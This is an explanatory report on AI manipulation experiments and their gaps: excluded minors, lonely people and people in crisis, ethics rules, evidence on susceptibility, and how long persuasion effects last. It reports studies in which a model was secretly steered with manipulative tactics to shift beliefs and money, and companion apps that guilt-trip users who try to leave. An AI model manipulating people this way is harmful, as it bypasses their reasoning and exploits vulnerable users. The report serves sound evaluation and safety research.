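# Vulnerable people and long-term use: what AI manipulation studies leave out, and whether their estimates can be corrected

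## Who is left out of AI manipulation studies, and why?

AI manipulation studies test how well a language model can change what people believe or do. In a typical experiment, an adult who does paid surveys online states an opinion, chats for about ten minutes with a model instructed to change it, and then states their opinion again. Researchers compare the shift with that of a control group that had no such chat. AI companies and the UK government's AI Security Institute run these experiments to learn how close current models are to reliably talking people into things, an ability that would be dangerous if misused.

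Chatbot users are a more varied group than the participants in AI manipulation studies. They include children and teenagers, people in a mental-health crisis, and lonely people who talk to a chatbot every evening for months. The experiments that state an age limit admit only adults. People in crisis and lonely people may well be in the samples, but none of the studies compared below reports counting them. Almost no participants in this research have talked with a persuading model for weeks.

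The evidence is mixed on whether manipulation works best on vulnerable people and over long periods, the conditions missing from these studies. If it does, the published figures are too low. This section first explains how the gaps arise, because excluding a group by rule affects the data differently from including only a few of its members.

### What the experiments measure

Persuasion here means any influence meant to change what a person believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing the person's reasoning. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) contrast it with rational persuasion, in which people get relevant facts and sound reasons and change their position only if these hold up to scrutiny. A chatbot selling a sleeping tablet uses rational persuasion if it sets out the trial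 results and side effects, but it manipulates an anxious user if it tells her that one more bad night could ruin her health, even if the tablet would do her good. The team calls the damage to her reasoning "process harm" and distinguishes it from "outcome harm", which arises only if the manipulation works and leaves her worse off.

Each kind of harm has its own measure. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after contact with the AI, compared with a control group. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. Researchers cannot tell from a before-and-after efficacy score whether a participant changed her mind because of a scare tactic or because of a good argument in the next sentence. The Google DeepMind team therefore call their measure "persuasive efficacy" and do not claim that manipulation alone produced the change.

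A capability estimate is a study's figure for how strongly a model can influence people, which developers use to judge the model's risk. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's exploratory threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company uses manipulation experiments as the basis for testing its models, including Gemini 3 Pro, for such misuse. King adds that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. This matters because the estimate comes from paid volunteers, while the threshold covers everyone who might talk to the model. The people a conclusion is meant to cover are its target population, and the rest of this section explains how the sample differs from that population.

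### One study from recruitment to debriefing

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people: 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. In each country, one experiment dealt with public policy, one with personal finance and one with health. All nine used Gemini 3 Pro. An internal Google DeepMind review board, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work.

Participants in the British finance experiment sign up through a crowd-working platform, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, and are told they will be trying out an AI investment service. They divide an imaginary £1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one, and are then randomly assigned to one of three conditions. In the control condition, they turn over static cards with analysts' opinions, which the researchers have picked to favour one fund. In the other two, they chat for at least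 five turns with a model that has a hidden goal of moving their money towards one fund. Under "explicit steering", the model's instructions also list manipulative tactics to use. Under "non-explicit steering", the instructions give the goal but no tactics, and forbid the model to invent information or deceive participants.

She then divides the £1,000 again. Two tests measure whether she will act on her choice. She can ask to see a financial adviser about her real money, and she can stake a £1 bonus on her strategy. The policy experiments used a petition and a donation instead, and the health experiments used a talk with a health adviser and a trial pack of a food supplement. She then fills in questionnaires about her trust in AI and her knowledge of finance. The session ends with a debriefing, which includes a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that she has understood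 it. She learns that nobody invested anything and that the researchers made up the funds. They also made up the campaign groups and the supplements in the other experiments.

The results are odds ratios. In the finance experiments, among people who initially opposed the fund that the model or the cards favoured, 327 switched sides under explicit steering and 175 did not, which gives odds of 1.87. With the cards, 153 switched and 282 did not, which gives odds of 0.54. Dividing the first odds by the second gives a ratio of 3.44. A ratio of 1 would mean that the chat did no better than the cards. In percentages, 65% switched after the chat and 35% after the cards, which is a large difference but well short of three times as many people. The table gives all the ratios, with explicit steering before the slash and non-explicit steering after it.

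| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing belief grew much stronger | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Belief switched sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Action without money | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Action with money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Ten of these 24 ratios have a 95% confidence interval that includes 1, and eight of those ten concern actions. The evidence that the model changed opinions is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changed actions. Finance is the exception, since 62% of participants staked money after the explicitly steered chat, compared with 52% after the cards.

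In health the model did poorly, and without explicit steering it strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. This may be partly because the health cards, which presented the arguments as reviews from a focus group, moved people more than the cards in the other two domains. Every set of cards was one-sided, so the ratios measure the effect of a chat relative to slanted reading, not relative to no influence. The same model will therefore look stronger in a domain where the cards are less persuasive.

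A second language model checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of the model's replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering, yet the two conditions changed participants' beliefs about policy about equally. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while disparaging an out-group and casting doubt on the media or other people were associated with more. These are correlations within conversations, and a model may well appeal to fear because a participant is already resisting. Still, the results show that a count of manipulative tactics is not a reliable measure of how effectively a model changes beliefs.

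Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their study used only text, with one person at a time and no real harm at stake. They leave highly personalised techniques that exploit vulnerable populations to future work, and say that mental health, companionship and romance still need testing. Results also differed by country, most of all between India and the other two countries, so even among paid adults the estimate depends on who takes part.

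### How the designs compare

Two other large projects recruited in much the same way, through Prolific, a British site that connects researchers with paid participants. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss politics with one of 19 models to find out which features make a model persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Neither project set out to study manipulation, and the models that beat the experts were instructed to argue with information, but both projects measured how strongly AI can influence people. Studies 1 to 3 of the second project dealt with political attitudes, while Study 4 dealt with donations to charity and used different rules, so they have separate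 rows here.

| Study | Recruitment | Minimum age | Mental-health screening | Length of conversation | Sessions | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Crowd-working platforms in the UK, US and India | Not reported | Not reported | Minutes not reported; at least 5 turns | One conversation, one sitting | Not reported |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, levers study | Prolific, UK | 18 | Not reported among the entry criteria | 9 minutes and 7 turns on average | One or more conversations | One month (Study 1) |
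| Hackenburg and colleagues, expert-persuader Studies 1–3 | Prolific | 18 | Not reported in the main text | Median 14 minutes, 6 turns | Several allowed, each on a new issue within a study | 5 to 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, expert-persuader Study 4 | Prolific | 18 | Not reported in the main text | Median 10 minutes, 5 turns | One | About 4.5 months |

"Not reported" means a study may or may not have excluded people. The Google DeepMind team may have set an age limit, and any of the teams may have screened for mental illness without mentioning it. They may also have screened nobody, in which case people with depression or in acute distress took part and their answers are included in the averages. A reader who assumes these people were excluded will think the samples are healthier than the evidence shows.

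In Studies 1 to 3 of the expert-persuader project, 4,055 people held 16,088 analysed conversations, or about four each, but each session within a study dealt with a different issue. A participant might discuss one policy on one day and another on the next, often with a different partner. The multiple sessions listed in the column are therefore not comparable to a month of conversations that all push the same belief.

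Follow-up surveys do not fill the gap either. A survey ten months later measures how much of the effect of a 14-minute conversation remains (a small part, in this case), but the experiment adds no further conversations on that issue in the meantime. In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a literature review whose updated version covers work up to October 2025, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) found that nearly all experiments measured persuasion immediately after exposure and that later follow-ups were rare.

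### Four routes out of a sample

People in the target population can be missing from the data because the study's written criteria exclude them, because the recruitment panel admits only adults, because they don't volunteer, or because they drop out.

Written exclusions are the easiest to see. The two Prolific projects required participants to be at least 18 and fluent in English. The levers study also turned away anyone who failed a short writing test. In the expert-persuader project, the researchers removed participants whom a language model judged not to be engaging properly. A person too distressed or exhausted to write a coherent paragraph might fail these checks, though nobody designed them to keep out vulnerable people.

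A recruitment panel's rules can exclude people before a study begins. Prolific opens accounts only to adults, so a study recruiting there would get no fifteen-year-olds even if its own protocol had no age limit. Panel rules and study protocols can both create a structural exclusion, which is a rule that gives a group no chance of entering the study. A teenager who lies about her age may get in, but the study then counts her as an adult, so researchers learn nothing about teenagers from her participation.

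Relying on volunteers filters people less strictly. It usually leaves some groups under-represented, meaning that they are in the study but make up a smaller share of it than of the target population. To take part, people need an account, a free half-hour and some willingness to talk to a stranger or a machine about a topic such as tax policy. The expert-persuader project also ran only in fixed four-hour windows each day. Hackenburg and colleagues list as a limitation that their participants chose to take part, and that people who would not opt into such conversations may respond differently.

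Dropping out looks like the least of the four. In the levers study, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after being assigned to a condition but before giving a final answer. In the expert-persuader project, 3.5% to 5.0% left after being matched with a partner. Both projects checked that losses of this size could not overturn their main results. That is reassuring for an average over the whole sample, but much less so for a rare group. If 40 people dropped out of a sample of 1,000 that included 20 people in acute crisis, all 20 could be among the 40, and the dropout rate would still be only 4%. These rates also leave out everyone who quit before being assigned or matched.

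The three groups that this report follows are left out for different reasons. Minors are excluded by age limits and adults-only survey panels, and where both apply, there are no data on minors to count or adjust. None of the studies compared here has a written rule excluding people in crisis. If they are missing, it is probably because they don't look for paid surveys or they quit partway through. This is a common-sense guess, as none of these papers reports a measurement that could confirm it.

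Nothing keeps lonely people out of these studies. They may even be overrepresented, because loneliness might draw people towards online tasks that offer someone to talk to. But the closing questionnaires in the Google DeepMind experiments had no item on loneliness, so nobody can analyse the lonely participants separately to see whether they were influenced more than the rest. The questionnaires covered attitudes to AI and familiarity with it, financial knowledge, appetite for financial risk, and concern about health.

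Hackenburg and colleagues split their participants in 14 ways, by demographic, political and psychological traits, and tested in each subgroup whether AI beat human persuaders. This comparison doesn't show which groups are easier to persuade, because AI could beat humans by the same margin in two groups even if one was far more persuadable than the other. People worry most about lonely users who are already attached to a particular chatbot. If any of them took part, they talked to an unfamiliar system about an unfamiliar topic, so the study did not test the effect of their attachment.

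### What the ethics rules permit

Much of this pattern comes from rules that exist for good reason. In 1979 a US national commission published the Belmont Report, which still shapes research ethics well beyond the United States. It rests on three principles. Respect for persons means that people decide for themselves whether to take part, and those less able to decide get extra protection. Beneficence means keeping harm low and weighing it against the benefit. Justice means that the burdens of research should not fall on people merely because they are easy to recruit or in a weak position. Some ethicists add that a group that never takes part doesn't benefit from the findings.

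Citing the report, Akbulut and colleagues say it is indefensible to deliberately cause real harm in an experiment. They also point out that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI practices that exploit people's vulnerabilities only where significant harm results or is likely. An ethical experiment cannot cause such harm, so the team measured small, largely make-believe losses as a proxy for larger ones. Ethics also limited how manipulative the model could be. The team could give it more aggressive instructions when a second language model took the place of the human participants.

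The American regulations turn these principles into procedures. They cover research that federal agencies fund or conduct, and many universities apply them more widely. A company with its own review board may also choose to follow them. Their central idea is minimal risk, which means that the harm or discomfort researchers expect is no greater than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine medical and psychological tests. This standard is hard to apply to manipulation studies because talking to a chatbot is now part of daily life, and so is advertising that plays on fear. One board could reasonably find a manipulative chat about supplements no worse than an evening of television, while another could hold that nobody should face deliberate psychological pressure without warning.

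The rules are light for short studies of healthy adults. Brief, harmless behavioural experiments can be exempt from full review, but only if the participants are adults and, where the experiment involves deception, have agreed in advance to be deceived. The easiest study to get approved is therefore a short one with adults, so even a team that does everything right can be pushed towards a design that leaves out vulnerable people and long-term use.

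Children come under additional rules. A review board may approve a study with minors if it carries no more than minimal risk, meaning the level of risk in daily life. Above that level, the study must either offer the child a direct benefit or carry only a minor increase over minimal risk and be likely to produce vital knowledge about a disorder or condition the child has. An experiment that tries to manipulate a healthy fourteen-year-old would neither benefit her directly nor study a disorder she has. If the board judges the risk to be more than minimal, the experiment can proceed only after a special federal review, which few studies go through.

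Below that age, researchers still need a parent's permission and the child's assent, meaning that any child old enough to agree must actively do so. Requiring permission can exclude teenagers who confide in a chatbot because they cannot talk to their parents, since they would first have to discuss the study with them.

No comparable rules bar people in crisis. US regulations require review boards to check for extra safeguards when participants are likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, for instance because their ability to make decisions is impaired, and boards judge this case by case. The obstacle for researchers is more practical. Anyone who asks participants about suicidal thoughts needs a plan for helping those who report them, and such a plan is hard to carry out on an anonymous platform with thousands of people a night. It is simpler to leave the question out, which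 may be one reason mental-health screening is so seldom mentioned, though no paper here gives this reason.

Consent normally means that people know what they are agreeing to, but a study cannot fairly test manipulation on participants who have been told that the chatbot will try to manipulate them. US rules let a review board approve a study without fully informed consent if the risk is minimal, the study could not practicably be run otherwise, and the participants' rights and welfare do not suffer. Where appropriate, the researchers must supply the missing information afterwards. The judgement about minimal risk therefore affects both whether a child may take part and whether anyone may be misled.

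The American Psychological Association's ethics code bars psychologists from deceiving people about research that they expect to cause severe emotional distress. Psychologists must also explain any deception as early as is feasible, preferably when the person finishes taking part and no later than the end of data collection. A good debriefing has to correct the false belief as well as admit the deception, which is why the Google DeepMind experiments end with a compulsory quiz. None of these studies has tested whether a quiz is enough for a person who was desperate when she began. King writes that Google DeepMind is still working out how to test efficacy ethically in higher-stakes conversations, such as those about deeply held personal beliefs, where users might be more susceptible.

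### Why most studies stop after one conversation

No regulation forbids a study that lasts a month. The obstacles are money, dropout and the debriefing.

In the expert-persuader project, participants earned about £12 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation cost roughly £2.80 per person. One such conversation every day for four weeks would cost about £78 per person, or £78,000 for a thousand people, before fees and surveys. Hackenburg and colleagues say they already recruited the largest samples that Prolific's pool, their timetable and their budget allowed. With a fixed budget, a team can run one four-week experiment or 28 single-conversation experiments of the same size, and it will answer more questions about prompts and models with the short ones.

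Long studies also lose participants. In the attitude experiments, 2,782 of the 4,055 participants (69%) gave their opinions again in a single follow-up survey. If a daily study lost 5% of its remaining participants at each of 28 sessions, only 24% would reach the end. They would hardly be a random sample, since people who find the chats tiresome or upsetting are more likely to leave than those who enjoy them. A single session avoids most of this dropout, so it is easy to see why researchers prefer it.

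Debriefing is the obstacle to long studies that more funding cannot remove. A participant in a single-session study believes a false claim about a supplement for perhaps half an hour, but in a four-week study she believes it for four weeks, and in that time she may buy something, stop a treatment or repeat the claim to her family. If the researchers correct her after the first session, they reveal what the experiment is about, and the later sessions no longer measure the same thing. An ethics board that accepts a brief deception as minimal risk may well refuse one that lasts four weeks.

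Some trials do last for weeks, mostly where the influence is meant to help. Noels and colleagues describe two such studies. In a three-week randomised trial, Kumar and colleagues tested whether a friendly AI companion kept people doing their mindfulness exercises. In a five-week study, Wu and colleagues used a phone app to curb problematic smartphone use. People in such trials presumably know what the system is for and want it to work, so the researchers have no false belief to correct at the end.

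## Are minors, lonely people and people in crisis easier to manipulate?

Leaving a group out of a study distorts the result only if that group would have responded differently. If fifteen-year-olds react to a manipulative chatbot just as thirty-year-olds do, an experiment on adults gives the right figure for both.

People who call a group vulnerable may mean that the same message influences its members more than it influences others, that its members encounter more manipulation, or that they lose more when manipulation works. Only the first claim is about susceptibility, so only it would make an efficacy figure from paid adult participants wrong for the group. The other two affect how much harm a model does at a given level of efficacy.

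Two groups can be equally susceptible to scams but lose very different amounts of money. In an invented example, both groups fall for 5% of the scams they meet. Members of the first group meet 40 scams a year and lose £20 each time they fall for one, or £40 a year on average. Members of the second meet only 10 but lose £400 each time, or £200 a year on average, which is five times as much.

Data on real crimes show a similar pattern. Powers Health's *who is at risk for cybercrime* (2024) describes a University College London analysis of more than 35,000 responses to a 2019–2020 crime survey in England and Wales. People aged 16 to 24 were the most likely to have experienced cybercrime, which the researchers attributed to the time they spend online. People aged 75 and over were the most likely to lose money and to be repeat victims. These results don't show which age group is easier to fool,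 because that would require knowing how many attempts each group encountered and ignored.

The same problem arises with chatbots. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a working paper (De Freitas, 2026), describes an audit of five major companion apps, which offer an ongoing friendship or romance with an AI character. All five used emotional pressure when people tried to leave, with lines such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" Someone who says goodnight to such an app every evening will face far more guilt-tripping than someone who uses a chatbot to fix spreadsheets. If lonely people use these apps more, they will face more manipulation even if they resist each attempt as well as anyone else.

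### What a test of susceptibility requires

To test whether lonely people are easier to manipulate, a study has to compare the effect of manipulation in each group, which is the shift in views after a manipulative chat minus the shift after a neutral one. Suppose lonely participants shift 12 points towards a chatbot's view after a manipulative chat and 4 points after a neutral one, while other participants shift 9 points and 1 point. The lonely participants moved further, but the manipulation accounts for 8 points in both groups, so the two are equally susceptible. Loneliness would count as a moderator, meaning a trait that changes the size of an effect, only if the effect differed between the groups.

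Researchers can randomly assign people to a manipulative chat, but they cannot randomly assign loneliness or age. Lonely participants may also be poorer or sleep worse than the others, and one of those differences may be the reason they respond more. This matters less for correcting an estimate, which requires only the size of the effect among lonely users, whatever causes it. But a developer who wants to protect those users also needs to know the cause.

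Researchers also need to measure loneliness before the first conversation, because a month of chatbot use may itself make people more or less lonely. And the outcome they measure has to be manipulation, or at least persuasion. Emotional dependence is worrying in its own right, but it is a different outcome, since a person can depend on a chatbot for company and still ignore its advice about her pension.

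Five experiments come close to such a test. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) put children and adults under pressure from a group of robots. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave adults a chatbot to use every day for four weeks, and *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) did the same for three weeks. *Susceptibility to Spear-Phishing Emails* (Lin, Capecci and colleagues, 2019) and *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* (Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues, 2024) sent younger and older adults fake phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into clicking a link or giving away information.

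| Study | Trait of interest | Known before exposure? | What the researchers randomised | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vollmer and colleagues | Being a child | Yes | Robots or working alone, within each age group | Repeating the robots' wrong answers |
| Fang and colleagues | Loneliness, attachment, dependence on the chatbot | Yes, except dependence (first measured after a week) | Text or voice, and topic, but not time spent | Loneliness, socialising, dependence, compulsive use |
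| Guingrich and Graziano | Loneliness, wish for company, psychological vulnerability | Yes | Companion chatbot or word games | Seeing the chatbot as humanlike; self-reported effect on relationships |
| Lin and colleagues | Older age | Yes | Everyone received the emails | Clicking a link |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | Older age | Yes | Everyone received the emails | Opening an email, clicking, submitting information |

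None of the studies that used conversational AI measured manipulation, and the findings on deception come from studies without it, so both are indirect evidence about susceptibility to a manipulative chatbot.

### Minors

Vollmer and colleagues used a method that the psychologist Solomon Asch devised in 1951. A participant sits with three others and says aloud which of three lines matches a target line. The right answer is obvious. The others answer first, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all give the same wrong answer. In Asch's original experiment, participants went along with the group on 32% of those rounds.

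The team tested 60 adults aged 18 to 69. A third of them judged the lines alone, a third sat with three people secretly working for the experimenters, and a third sat with three humanoid robots, each 58 centimetres tall. The human group made the adults less accurate on the 12 rigged rounds, and 83% of their mistakes matched the group's answer. The robots had no detectable effect on the adults.

The team then tested 43 children aged seven to nine at a primary school, either alone or with the robots. The robots made the children less accurate on the rigged rounds but not on the other six, so the novelty of sitting with robots cannot fully explain the drop. Of the children's wrong answers on the rigged rounds, 74% matched the robots' answer, compared with about half if they had picked at random between the two wrong lines.

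This is the clearest evidence that minors are easier to manipulate, but it has several weaknesses. The team analysed the two age groups as separate experiments and reported no test of the difference between them. The adult result is also imprecise because there were only 20 adults per condition. The 95% confidence interval for the robots' effect on adults' odds of a correct answer ranges from a reduction of more than a third to more than a doubling, so the team could easily have missed a small effect in adults.

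The settings also differed. The adults came to a university laboratory, while the children took part at their own school, where an experimenter told them they were doing an "eye test". The children may have deferred to the adult who had brought the robots in. Vollmer and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that the robots would still have exerted pressure, if only on their owner's behalf. The team did not test children with human companions, because it is hard to get several children to act convincingly, so this experiment cannot establish whether the children were more easily swayed in general or took small robots more seriously than the adults did.

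When robots give a wrong answer aloud, the pressure on a child to repeat it is close to manipulation, because it works without giving her any reason to change her mind. But the experimenters recorded only what the children said, and a child who sees which line matches may still copy the robots to avoid standing out. Earlier research on age and social influence, which Vollmer and colleagues summarise, gives conflicting results, although some of it finds that people become harder to influence as they grow older.

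The findings on these children are weak evidence about teenagers who use chatbots, because an eight-year-old under pressure from three robots is in a different situation from a fifteen-year-old in a private conversation with a fluent language model. De Freitas suggests that adolescents may be especially vulnerable to companion apps because their social sensitivity develops ahead of their impulse control. That mechanism is reasonable, but the experiment he cites, in which manipulative farewells kept people talking for longer, sampled the general population and did not compare teenagers with adults. He also cites a survey in which nearly three-quarters of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, but this only measures exposure.

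### Lonely people

Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study. The chatbot had no instructions to change anyone's mind. The team measured how lonely people felt, how much they socialised, how emotionally dependent on the chatbot they became and how compulsively they used it.

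People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end of the study, even after the team adjusted for how lonely they had been at the start. They also socialised less and were more dependent on the chatbot. These differences were small. One standard deviation more of daily use went with 0.03 points more loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, about 4% of the spread between participants at the start. It also went with 0.10 points more dependence on a five-point scale, about 14% of the spread.

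This link does not show that heavy use makes people lonely, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum. Their daily averages ranged from one minute to almost 28. Suppose a woman's partner leaves her in the second week. She has nobody to talk to in the evenings, so she talks to ChatGPT for longer, and in the fourth week she reports feeling lonelier. The break-up explains both changes, and adjusting for her loneliness on the first day would not account for it, because she and her partner were still together then. To find out whether longer use does harm, researchers would have to randomly assign people to longer or shorter daily use.

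The random assignment to text or voice gives better evidence, though not about susceptibility. At the same level of use, people assigned to either voice ended slightly less lonely and less dependent than people assigned to text. But the assignment also affected daily use, which averaged 6.2 minutes with the engaging voice and 4.4 minutes with text. Comparing people with equal use may therefore mean comparing unusually keen text users with ordinary voice users, and the two groups may differ in other ways.

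Loneliness at the start strongly predicted loneliness at the end, but this shows only that lonely people tended to stay lonely, not that the chatbot affected them more. Participants with a stronger tendency to become attached to other people, measured before the study began, ended it lonelier than others who had started at the same level. People who had used companion chatbots before became more dependent. Both findings come from exploratory analyses, and the study had no group without a chatbot, so strongly attached people might have become lonelier over those four weeks anyway.

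Among people who scored high on dependence after the first week, those with the engaging voice ended the study less dependent than those with text. This goes against the common fear that a warmer, more humanlike chatbot increases dependence most in people already prone to it. The finding is hard to interpret, though, because participants had already used their version of the chatbot for a week when the team first measured dependence.

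Guingrich and Graziano did include a group without a chatbot. They randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. They measured loneliness on the first day, before participants knew which task they would get. In all, 155 people finished, 78 of them in the Replika group.

Overall, Replika had no detectable effect on loneliness, social health or relationships compared with the word games. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the third week. The app did not prove especially habit-forming. Among people who answered a follow-up survey four weeks after the study, 22% of the Replika users and 62% of the word-game players said they had continued.

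The researchers had expected lonelier people to anthropomorphise the chatbot more, or treat it as if it had a mind and feelings, but the correlation was only 0.03. With 78 people, the true value could plausibly be between about −0.2 and 0.25, so a strong link is unlikely but a weak one is possible. People who had a stronger desire for someone to talk to on the first day did anthropomorphise the chatbot more, with a correlation of 0.40. There was no such correlation among the word-game players. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike also reported that it had affected their relationships more, and they mostly described the effect as helpful.

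Chronically lonely people may distrust others and want little contact, so being lonely is not the same as wanting company. Guingrich and Graziano suggest this may be why their two measures gave such different results. If they are right, a study that sorts people by loneliness could miss those a chatbot affects most, because it would group people who want company with those who have withdrawn.

None of this research tested for manipulation. The Replika participants judged for themselves whether the app had helped or harmed their relationships, and people can't reliably report influence they haven't noticed. The researchers also didn't randomise how humanlike the chatbot seemed, so people who were already inclined to think it had good effects may also have been inclined to think it had a mind.

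De Freitas expects manipulative farewells to keep people chatting longer if researchers first increase participants' attachment to the companion, for example through repeated or more personal conversations. An experiment testing this would randomise attachment as well as manipulation, so it could show whether attachment itself makes people more susceptible, which the existing studies cannot do.

### People in crisis

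None of the five experiments recruited people because they were in crisis, so they give no direct estimate of how a manipulative chatbot would affect someone who is suicidal or has just lost a child. The nearest evidence comes from Guingrich and Graziano, who used five first-day measures to sort their Replika users into a more vulnerable group of 31 and a less vulnerable group of 47. The measures were the number of current mental-health conditions, loneliness, social health, self-esteem and neuroticism.

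The researchers had predicted that the vulnerable group would report larger effects on their relationships, but it did not, either overall or at any of the three surveys. This is only weak evidence against the idea that vulnerability in general makes people easier to influence, because a study with groups of this size can reliably detect only a fairly large difference, of around two-thirds of a standard deviation. People can also have an anxiety disorder without being in crisis, so the vulnerable group may have included nobody in crisis.

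In a second analysis, however, the same researchers used a statistical model with 20 predictors and found that people with more mental-health difficulties saw the chatbot as more humanlike. With that many predictors and only 78 people, such a model will often pick up chance patterns. When the researchers used a stricter method that discards weak predictors, it discarded mental health but kept the wish for company.

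The cybercrime survey also found that people in worse mental health were more likely to fall victim. As with age, this may reflect how often criminals reach them or how they spend their time online. The causation may also be reversed, since losing savings to fraud can harm mental health.

Despair could make a person easier to manipulate, because she grasps at any offer of relief, or harder, because she is too withdrawn to engage with a persuader. A crisis can also make someone receptive to good influence. De Freitas cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. These are self-reports with no comparison group. If they are accurate, they show that a chatbot can matter a great deal to a person in crisis, but not whether she is easier to manipulate than other people.

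### Older people and phishing emails

Researchers have repeatedly tried to deceive older people in their own homes, over a period of weeks, by sending them fake phishing emails. Participants did not know that the emails were part of the research. This report follows three other groups, and none of the studies discussed here tested them in this way. The phishing studies hardly need a control group, because people cannot click on a link in an email they never received.

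Pehlivanoglu and colleagues sent 60 such emails over 30 days to 182 healthy adults aged 18 to 90. Each participant got one point for opening any of the emails, one for clicking any link and one for ever submitting information. Older participants scored higher. This pattern was strongest among older people who had poor working memory and carried a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. The score is only a rough measure of deception, because someone who opens every email gets a point even if she believes none of them.

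Other studies have found conflicting effects of age. According to Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, experiments that send fake emails to unsuspecting people have consistently found older people more vulnerable, while laboratory tests have given mixed results. In one of those tests, older participants were better at telling phishing from genuine emails, and in another, young adults were more likely to give sensitive information to fake websites. *It's the deceiver and the receiver* (Kleitman, Law and Kay, 2018) attributes conflicting results in phishing research to the lack of a standard measure of susceptibility.

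Another explanation is that laboratory participants know they are looking for fakes, which makes the task much easier. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues tested the same people in the laboratory and at home. Those who were worse at spotting phishing in the laboratory were somewhat more likely to fall for it at home, but the correlation was only −0.21, so laboratory performance accounted for about 4% of the differences in how susceptible people were at home. Participants in AI manipulation studies also know they are in a study, so a group's susceptibility there may be a poor guide to its susceptibility at home.

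Mood also seems to matter, at least among older people. *Uncovering Susceptibility Risk to Online Deception in Aging* (Ebner, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) compared users aged 18 to 37, 62 to 74 and 75 to 89. In both older groups, people who reported fewer positive feelings were more likely to click on the links. In the oldest group, people with poorer short-term memory were also more likely to click. A University of Florida news article gives "unhappiness or loneliness" as examples of this low mood, but the published result is about positive feelings, which a person can lack without being lonely. *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults*, a review, cites a proposal that reducing loneliness might protect older people from online fraud, but finds no consensus on what prevents such fraud.

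Lin and colleagues sent 100 young and 58 older people one fake email a day for 21 days and recorded their clicks with a browser plug-in. Of the participants, 43% fell for at least one email, and older women were the most susceptible. Young users became less susceptible over the three weeks, while older users stayed about the same. The difference between the age groups therefore changed during the study, which a single session could not have shown.

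*Susceptibility to Spear-Phishing Emails* also reports that the two age groups differed in which persuasive techniques and topics worked on them. A group may therefore be highly susceptible to an email that appeals to authority but not to one that offers a bargain. If the same holds for chatbots, no single figure will describe how susceptible teenagers or lonely people are, and researchers would have to test several kinds of manipulation on each group before they could say that its members are easier to manipulate.

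## Does manipulation grow stronger with repeated conversations?

Young adults who received phishing emails every day for three weeks became harder to fool. People who talk to a manipulative chatbot for three weeks might do the same, or they might come to trust it and become easier to manipulate. A study of a single conversation cannot show which happens, even if the researchers contact participants again months later.

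A follow-up survey after one conversation measures durability, which is how much of the effect remains later, while accumulation is how the effect changes with further conversations. Suppose a chatbot moves a woman 8 points towards its view on a 100-point scale, and a week later 4 of those points remain. If a second conversation then moves her another 8 points, she ends up 12 points from where she started. If it moves her only 4 points because she has heard the arguments before, she ends up at 8. A survey taken just before the second conversation would show a 4-point shift in both cases, so it can't measure accumulation.

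To test properly whether manipulation grows stronger with repetition, researchers would randomly assign people to have one conversation or many about the same belief, and compare both groups with people who had neutral chats on the same schedule. Each study below did only part of this.

### How much of one conversation's effect lasts

In the levers study of political persuasion, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again after a month. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

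The expert-persuader study has a longer follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in its three attitude experiments the same questions again, a median of ten months after the conversations. Among the people who answered, AI had originally moved opinions by 12.9 points more than a chat about a non-political topic. By the follow-up, the difference was 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), so the share of the effect that survived could be anywhere from about 3% to a quarter. The effect of the human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The team did not preregister the follow-up analysis, but they reused the statistical models from the original experiments.

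In the original experiment, AI raised donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus. About four and a half months later, the team gave participants a new £1 bonus and asked again how much they wanted to donate. Neither AI nor the professional fundraisers had a detectable effect on this second decision. Some participants may have stopped giving because they felt they had already done their share, without thinking any less of the charity.

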